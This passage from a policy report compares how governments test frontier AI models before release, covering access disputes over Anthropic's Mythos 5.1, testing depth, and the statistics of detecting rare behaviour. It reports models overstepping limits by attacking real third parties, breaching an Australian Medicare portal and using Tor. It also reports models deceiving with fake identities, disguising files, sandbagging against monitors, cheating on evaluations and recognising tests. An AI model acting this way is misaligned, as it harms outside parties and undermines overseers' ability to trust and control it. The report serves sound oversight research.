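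De Zoete played down the loss. According to Mint, he told the committee that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and he pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before release. This is a fair answer if the aim is to learn what the best models can do in general, but tests of Astra cannot show how well Anthropic's safeguards work or how Mythos 5.1 behaves when left to act alone.

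ENISA got access to Mythos 5 at about the same time. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The Commission had held enforceable powers over general-purpose models since August, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access. He also confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which had already replaced the model the agency was testing.

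ENISA got access to Astra much faster. By 11 September, eight days after Astra's release, the agency was testing it alongside Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both companies dealt with the same US government, so the difference suggests that a developer's willingness to give access still mattered a good deal.

ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, confirmed that the agency also runs some open Chinese models on its own secure systems, according to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*. The EU could therefore examine Chinese models more freely than the most restricted models from an allied country.

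On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the office made the request because the companies are American, and that the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model".

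The officials were all anonymous, and nobody has published the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is also unclear when the White House made the request or which models it affected. Two days before the report appeared, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that UK AISI would not get the companies' new models, but neither company confirmed this.

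The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the record, because UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Astra before their release. The American testers may have had both models even earlier, in which case the policy was in force and caused no trouble. If they did not, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Reports describe this as a request, and no source mentions a legal penalty for ignoring it. But the Commerce Department could still restore the licence requirement, so Anthropic might well have treated the request as an instruction.

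### October to December: Britain regains access

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a London speech that the government had been working closely with the US to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

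Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he would not call the arrangement permanent. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Four weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model that UK AISI had already tested. That testing is the best evidence that the reversal was real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as other outside testers.

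Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI appears to have announced that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. This mattered less by late November, because a stronger model had replaced it and security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's vetting programme. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for the newer model in the same way. But such programmes give customers access after release, which is too late for a government to report a problem before launch.

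The EU gained less. There is no public sign that ENISA received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2, and the reported reversal concerned only the British institute. The AI Office has instead used its power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security incidents, including how outsiders evaluate their models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Experts doubt that the AI Act covers accidents in tests of unreleased models, but a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

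European ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, acknowledged that some parts of the world might see AI safety as "their own business and not ours", but said she did not share that view. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported that Hungary had proposed mandatory independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories. If the EU adopted the proposal, it would still need American cooperation to place evaluators in companies based in California.

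### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has never said publicly why it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and, according to Bloomberg, did not tell the institute either. There are at least three possible motives.

One explanation is that the US government wanted it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the White House request, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic's announcement partly supports this, because the company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. The government therefore had some role in deciding which foreign partners got the model, but it remains unproven that anyone in Washington asked Anthropic to exclude the British institute before 1 September.

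Unnamed British officials suspected a commercial motive, telling the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ticong traces the reports of concern inside Whitehall to that newspaper's unnamed sources, so the coverage in several outlets is not independent confirmation. The theory also fits poorly with Anthropic's actions. The company was adding Glasswing partners abroad until the June order, and it gave UK AISI the next Mythos model in November. It is also hard to see what Anthropic would gain commercially from shutting out a government tester, which is not a competitor.

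Anthropic might also have become more cautious after the July evaluation in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project. But no source connects that evaluation to Anthropic's exclusion of every organisation outside the United States, and caution about one British test would not explain excluding them all.

The government's wishes are the most likely explanation. They account for the nationality rule, Anthropic's silence and the return of access within a month of the reported reversal. But the evidence is circumstantial, and its most important link still comes from unnamed officials.

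### Should the home government test first?

The American official argued that the United States should secure its own systems before its partners receive a new model. A model like Mythos can find unknown flaws, and whoever has it first can repair their own networks before others learn where to look. Even a friendly government might find a flaw in software that American agencies use and not disclose it, because intelligence services can exploit unrepaired flaws. UK AISI passes findings to national security partners, so this worry has some basis.

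Theft and leaks are a second concern. Every additional tester means more accounts that a spy could steal and more staff who know what the model can do, and the risk is greater when the model's safeguards are off. The Commission's vague answer about how it would protect GPT-5.5-Cyber would not have reassured a developer worried about security. The British evaluation in July also gave the US government an example of a foreign test going wrong.

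These risks are real, but keeping a model in its home country does not remove them. A foreign tester can often use the model through the developer's servers without holding its files. American companies had serious accidents of their own in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the research platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations.

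A British spokesperson replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Tests in one country can harm another. Mint reported that AI models had targeted an Australian government website, among other systems, during testing. In December, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to protect data and software updates from future quantum computers. A weakness in either standard would affect every country that relies on it.

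American testing protects allies to some extent. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to repair flaws that successive Claude models found, and people in Britain receive those repairs too. But American reviewers have little reason to search systems that only an ally uses. Narayan said two pilot projects in the British government had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Britain would probably have to find most weaknesses of that kind itself.

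The argument about securing American systems supports a short head start for US testers. It gives much weaker support for keeping allies out until after release, when American companies are already using the model. A two-week head start would do an ally little harm if the developer began sharing early enough, but a three-month one would do more. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 12 weeks and Mythos 5.1 after 10, so a government that waits as long as ENISA did will usually be testing a model that has already been replaced.

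## How deeply and how often each government tests

Two governments can test the same model in the same week and learn very different things about it. One may have a version without safeguards, a record of the model's reasoning, and staff who can recognize dangerous answers, while the other has a few days with the access an ordinary customer gets.

### What makes a test deep

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an outside tester: use of the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels of access. The lowest level gives black-box access and little information, which the paper suggests might suit a minor update. The middle level adds substantial documentation and "grey-box" access to some internal signals, such as the probability the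 model gives to each possible next word, which can make results less noisy. The highest level gives full white-box access, including the ability to train the model further, and might suit a model with a large jump in capability. The paper proposes these levels because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without defining it.

Safeguards-off access, which a tester needs to measure capability rather than refusals, counts as black-box in this scheme because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester with an ordinary account may get too few answers for a statistically sound result, because developers limit how fast customers can send requests. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can tighten the model's refusals for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who spends a week asking about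 nerve agents might well be flagged, and could then judge the model to be safer than it is for most users.

Test results from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the developer finishes training it, can go out of date, as with the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A government can reduce this problem by testing the checkpoint at length and repeating the main tests on the final version, but the developer must then give access twice.

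Testers cannot always tell from a score how a model earned it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester who saw only final answers might have credited models with skills they had not shown. Some dangerous behaviour also appears only in the record of a model's steps. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Mythos created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, then rewrote files to make them look harmless.

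Reading the chain of thought can help testers tell a real limit from a refusal or from "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming in a test), but it is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Testers still can't entirely rule out sandbagging by reading the reasoning, and they have even less evidence without it. Models may also recognise who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside its test environment had identified the institute by name. White-box access offers another check because testers can examine the model's internal activity as well as its output. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which this produced more robust results than prompts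 alone.

Evaluators often have little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations they describe last more than 20 working days. Longer access lets testers write new tests for a particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. Safeguard tests may need more of this time as defences improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute's attackers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Forty times that would be 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour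 days for one expert. A small team with a week might then run out of time before breaking the safeguards and report that they had held.

Testers also have to repeat each task, because a model does not respond the same way every time. If it succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A tester who has the budget for only ten runs therefore cannot tell whether a new model is better than the last one unless the difference is large. Long runs cost more, but short ones can understate what a model can do, so a tester on a fixed budget has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones.

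A reassuring result covers only the dangers the tester looked for. The dangers UK AISI studies include cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, influence over people, and the skills a model would need to escape human control. Success rates on its self-replication tests, which check whether a model could copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But according to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It is unclear from her remark whether the institute had tested that version of Grok, or had checked whether it would produce such images.

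Someone also has to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. The New York Times reported that testers at UK AISI got an unnamed chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax at home. Any tester could see that the safeguard had failed, but only a specialist could tell whether the instructions were sound, and it may take someone with a security clearance to tell whether they went beyond what hostile groups already know.

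Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that decisions such as when to stop testing, or whether to count a refusal as a success, affect how safe a model appears, but that nobody requires developers to disclose them as decisions. Without the developer's records of these decisions, a tester who gets different results may not be able to tell why.

### How six governments compare

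Kenya, which is drafting duties for AI providers, represents governments with little testing capacity. "Unknown" does not mean "no". The table omits the number of runs because it is generally unknown for all six governments.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan | Singapore | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off access | Frequently | In some tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
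| Version tested | Unreleased and released models | Pre-release snapshots and released models | Released models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sight of the model's reasoning | Unknown | Partial for Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days under the executive order; actual time unknown | Under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None documented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
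| Risk areas | Cyber and other national security risks | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control, safeguards, influence on people | Cyber, through ENISA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classified knowledge | Yes | Works with national security agencies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

American testers may have the deepest access, but outsiders know about it mainly from the terms of agreements and from officials. UK AISI publishes more about individual tests, including what it failed to finish. This makes the limits of its tests easier to see, but doesn't show that they are shallower than American ones.

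The EU has a legal remit over a broad range of systemic risks. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, handles the EU's known tests of restricted American models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

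Japan wants to test more. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reported that on 14 July 2026 the cabinet approved a plan to expand its institute's capabilities substantially by working more closely with foreign agencies and developers. According to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, the government also hopes this cooperation will bring early access to the latest models. That hope suggests Japan had little early access at the time.

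*Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), mentions joint pre-deployment evaluations by Britain with Japan, Singapore and the United States. UK AISI's list of publications includes evaluations with the United States, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but none with Japan or Singapore. For those two countries, the brief may be referring to exercises in which several institutes compare their testing methods, which need not involve an unreleased model.

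### Staff, money and publication

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, says the institute received £240 million in 2025. That would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year, so the two figures may well describe the same money. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

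CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is small by comparison. According to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre hired a director in April 2026 who was gone within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been running it since, while still leading the institute. The centre's current headcount is unknown. But its budget understates what the United States can do, because the NSA and other security agencies have their own role under Executive Order 14409 and presumably their own money for it.

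Press reports from the summer of 2026 give slightly different sizes for what is probably the same EU team. Dagens PS put the whole AI Office at about 145 people and cited an estimate by the researcher Théophile Touzet that 35 of them worked on the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37. AP reported that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". If those were extra staff, the team would roughly double, but AP may have been describing the existing unit as it took up its new powers.

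Either way, the team is well short of the 150 or more people that Dagens PS says the work will probably require. The newspaper largely blames EU pay scales, which compete poorly with private AI salaries. According to tportal, the unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its officials have to enforce the law as well as test models, whereas UK AISI has no enforcement duties. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models as of March 2025, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations.

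The AI Office's spending on testing is unknown. The current staff and budgets of the Japanese and Singaporean institutes are also unknown, so it is impossible to say whether either institute could make good use of a frontier model if a developer offered one soon.

Governments' publication of test results varies as much as their funding. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks 25 days after that model's release. It publishes less detail on other work. Its trends report gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so it is of limited use to a government that wants to know about a particular model. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, AP reported.

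### How often: a count of ten releases

The table below covers ten releases of closed models between August 2025 and November 2026. A "yes" requires a published statement that the government tested the model, or had it for testing, before the developer released it to customers or selected partners. A "no" requires a statement that the government did not have the model by then. If a government tested a model but the date is uncertain, the timing is "unclear". All other cases are "unknown", since a lack of documentation does not prove that no test took place.

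| Release | UK AISI before release | EU bodies before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Yes | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Yes | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Tested; timing unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Unknown |
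| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Reportedly no | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Tested; timing unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Yes | Unknown |

UK AISI has a documented pre-release test for six of the ten models in the sample, or eight if both unclear cases count. One of the unclear cases is Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced it on 30 September with restricted access, and a minister confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The EU has no documented pre-release test for any of the ten.

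The table has no column for the United States because every entry would be "unknown". This is due more to the sources than to a lack of American testing, since the count relies mainly on British publications and press reports. Developers' own safety documents may record American tests that the count misses. CAISI (now CAISSI) has a long record of evaluations, so it very likely tested some of these models.

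Japan, Singapore and Kenya must have missed at least two of the ten. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and Anthropic initially kept Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation. It is unknown whether the three countries missed any of the other eight.

The sample has only ten models. Seven come from Anthropic and none from Meta or xAI, partly because the arguments over Mythos were so heavily reported. The sample also leaves out most of the smaller updates that developers ship between major models, so a government could test a much smaller share of releases than its share here suggests. Each "yes" could mean months of work or, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few days.

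### Testing after release

Testing an open model after release can be deeper than most testing before release. A government with enough computing power can study the model's internals, run it any number of times and train it further to remove its safeguards. The released version never changes, so another institute can repeat the work exactly. In a study published in October 2026, UK AISI used this access to examine open biological models. It found that removing dangerous material from a model's training data was an effective safeguard, but might not survive further training.

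In a preliminary joint assessment, the British and American institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. This is useful to any government deciding how urgently to strengthen its defences. Because open models lag behind closed ones, a government that tests a closed model thoroughly when it comes out gets some warning of what anyone will be able to download later. That warning is getting shorter, as UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

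When developers sell a model through an interface, testing it after release is a much weaker substitute for testing it before. A tester with an ordinary account faces the public safeguards and usage limits, and the developer can change the model between tests. A government may also be unable to buy the version that worries it most. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users.

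An ordinary account is still the right way to find out whether the product people use will give dangerous help, and testers can keep trying for months instead of days. They can also check whether a fix has worked. But they cannot establish how capable the model would be if somebody stole it or found a jailbreak the testers had missed.

The EU can partly avoid this problem because the Commission can demand deeper access to a model already on its market. But the Commission has a few dozen officials to cover all the major developers, so it will have to choose which models to examine closely.

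## How unequal testing leaves risks undetected

A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a government that can do only a few runs may miss a worrying behaviour that another government finds with more. If each run has the same independent chance of showing the behaviour, this difference in detection is easy to calculate. The difference is harder to judge when a government's tests cannot bring out the behaviour at all, however often it repeats them.

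### How many runs it takes to see a behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs. Each run then has a probability of 1 − p of showing nothing. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, all n of them show nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one reveals the behaviour is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 5% of runs, an institute that makes 40 runs has an 87% chance of seeing it, one that makes 10 has a 40% chance, and one that makes 2 has a 10% chance. The detection gap, the difference between two governments' chances of seeing the behaviour, is 77 percentage points between the largest and smallest testers.

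Pooling all 52 runs raises the chance of seeing the behaviour to 93%. That is also the chance that at least one of the three institutes sees it while working alone. But if the institutes do not share what they find, the one with two runs still has only a 10% chance of learning about it.

| Share of runs in which the behaviour appears | 2 runs | 10 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
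| 5% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | Over 99% |

The gap between 10 runs and 40 is widest in the middle row. Both testers will probably notice a common behaviour and miss a very rare one, so unequal testing matters most for behaviours in between.

Ten clean runs are also weaker evidence than they may seem. A tester who does ten runs has about a one in twenty chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 26% of runs. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs. Even rarer behaviours still matter, because customers run a popular model far more often than testers do. A behaviour that appears once in a million runs would almost certainly not show up in 500 test runs, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion customer runs.

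The same arithmetic applies to how often a government tests. Suppose a developer makes four releases and the 5% behaviour appears in only one of them. A government that makes 40 runs on one randomly chosen release has a 22% chance of finding the behaviour, because it has only a one-in-four chance of picking the right release. If it instead made ten runs on each release, it would have a 40% chance. This favours testing every release, at least for behaviours that short, simple runs can reveal.

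### UK AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's study of Astra provides measured rates for the formula. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model attempting a hard cybersecurity exercise would attack third parties unconnected to it. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. Typically, the model under test started with a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people the tested model encountered, so nothing reached a real network. The team ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's cyber filters off. AI graders classified the results, and researchers checked that the grading matched their own judgement.

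GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios. At these rates, another institute making ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour in Astra but only a 48% chance in Sol. A government that ran only a few tests on Sol could easily have missed the behaviour and then thought it was new in Astra.

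Those percentages assume that the ten runs are drawn from across the whole set of scenarios, which matters because some scenarios lead to misbehaviour much more often than others. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, it carried out attacks in 26 of 50 runs. As an extreme example, suppose a model misbehaves half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, so that the overall rate is 5%. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 40 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour, while running each of the ten scenarios four times raises that chance to 94%.

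When the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, attacks on the same ten scenarios fell to 4 in 49 runs. Ten runs would almost certainly reveal the behaviour at the higher rate, but would reveal it only 57% of the time at the lower one. Two institutes could therefore use the same model, scenarios and number of runs and still reach different conclusions because one had written clearer instructions.

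The 29.2% rate is also not a precise estimate of what Astra would do outside a test. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate. On the other hand, Astra often considered whether parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. It occasionally spotted real flaws in the simulation, but also claimed to see some that were not there. Souly and colleagues think its suspicion of being in a simulation may have driven some of the attacks. They still found the behaviour concerning, because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. OpenAI's filters would also probably have blocked much of this activity in the version customers use.

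The length of a run can matter more than the number of runs. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A tester who stopped those 12 runs after five hours would have recorded no successes. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have cut off at least half of its successful runs.

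Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about this result. The models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders, and a configuration error let them reach internal systems more easily than UK AISI had intended. These points make the test weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, but they do not help a tester who lacks the resources for a two-day run.

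A tester may also miss a behaviour that occurs during a run. If graders catch only half the cases of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, 40 runs give a 64% chance of detecting it, compared with 87% if they catch every case. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of UK AISI's cyber tests. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 74% chance of including at least one attempt, though the tester might not notice it.

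### Blind spots that more runs cannot fix

All of this assumes that the behaviour will appear eventually if the tester keeps going. It may not, because the model may recognise the test, or the scenarios may leave out whatever triggers the behaviour. Let c be the probability that a set of tests cannot bring out the risk at all. The chance of detection is then:

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

This can never exceed 1 − c, however many runs the tester makes. Nobody can measure c directly, because testers do not know what they have failed to think of, so the following figures are only illustrative.

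Suppose c, the chance that the tests cannot bring out the behaviour, is 30%, and that otherwise the behaviour appears in 5% of runs. An institute that makes 40 runs has a 61% chance of finding it. Ten more runs would raise this to 65%, but no number of runs could raise it above 70%.

The ten extra runs could instead go to a second institute. Its tests also have a 30% chance of being unable to detect the risk, but its methods differ enough that the two institutes' blind spots are independent. Together, the institutes have a 72% chance of finding the behaviour, which is slightly better than the first institute could achieve with any number of extra runs of its own tests.

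If the second institute instead copies the first one's scenarios, tools and grading, both will be blind to the same things. Their joint chance of detection is then 65%, the same as if the first institute had made ten more runs itself. Real institutes probably share some blind spots but not all. If both are blind in two-thirds of the cases in which one is, the joint chance is 68%.

The published results on Astra suggest that differences in test method matter a good deal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and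 Astra never did. UK AISI, which ran Astra about 500 times, found Sol better at staying within scope.

Both results could be right. UK AISI chose situations in which the task was very hard and the legitimate routes had already failed, while OpenAI's coding tasks presumably included many ordinary ones. But a government with only OpenAI's figures would have had no reason to suspect that Astra was worse than Sol in any setting, and another 54,000 tasks of the same kind might not have changed that.

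UK AISI knew where to look because it and developers had already seen an attack of this kind in July. An institute without that experience might not have thought of the test. Even UK AISI could have missed other dangers, since Souly and colleagues consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant form of bad behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompts and the tools connected to them.

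Institutes that use the same testing software may share its faults. When Astra asked for permission to attack, it received an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. This was the standard automated reply in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs. Another institute using the same default reply might see the same behaviour and mistake it for independent confirmation, even though both results depended partly on the wording of one message.

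### Four ways in which a risk gets past governments

Finding a dangerous behaviour is only part of protecting people from it. A government may never test the model, or may test it and miss the problem. Testers or developers may find the problem but fail to tell the people who need to know. Sometimes the people who know have no power to act.

These failures compound. Suppose a government tests 80% of releases, has a 61% chance of finding a given risk when it tests, reports 95% of the risks it finds to developers and persuades them to fix 70% of the risks it reports. The chance that its work leads to a fix is about 32%, and would be only 53% even if it found every risk in the models it tested. That government might gain more from access to the remaining releases, or from some power over developers, than from another hundred test runs.

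Mythos 5.1 is a clear example of one failure, since foreign governments could not test it before release. The other three are harder for outsiders to see, but two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how they can happen.

#### UK AISI's July runs

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Both models had already been released when UK AISI ran these tests.

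According to AISI, 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its runs (21%) and Sol in 1 (3%). If runs were independent, a tester who did ten would have about a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once with Mythos 5, and about a 25% chance with Sol. These estimates are rough because the agents shared the real internet, so the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

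The institute's own set-up contributed to what happened. OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route. But UK AISI found similar behaviour in runs without this error, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour.

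UK AISI nearly missed the behaviour during its own testing. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Nothing built into the evaluation had detected the behaviour. The institute had also tested Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, yet it described the July behaviour as new. Either the earlier tests had not provoked anything similar or the testers had not noticed it, and the institute is now checking past evaluations for cases it missed.

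After the discovery, UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, told the software platform GitHub and other affected parties, worked with both developers and published an account. A human reviewer had already rejected the malicious code. Scientific American reported that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed and that the agents had not broken out of its isolated test systems.

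#### The Australian Medicare portal

Information travelled much more slowly after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had the task of researching medical spending, and it found a way around the portal's restrictions when it could not get the data it wanted. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

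| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
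| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government, including at least 29 after its staff had recorded the incident. It found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs from training and evaluation, so the size of the search may explain part of the earlier delay, but the later delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the government then took another nine days to inform its AI institute.

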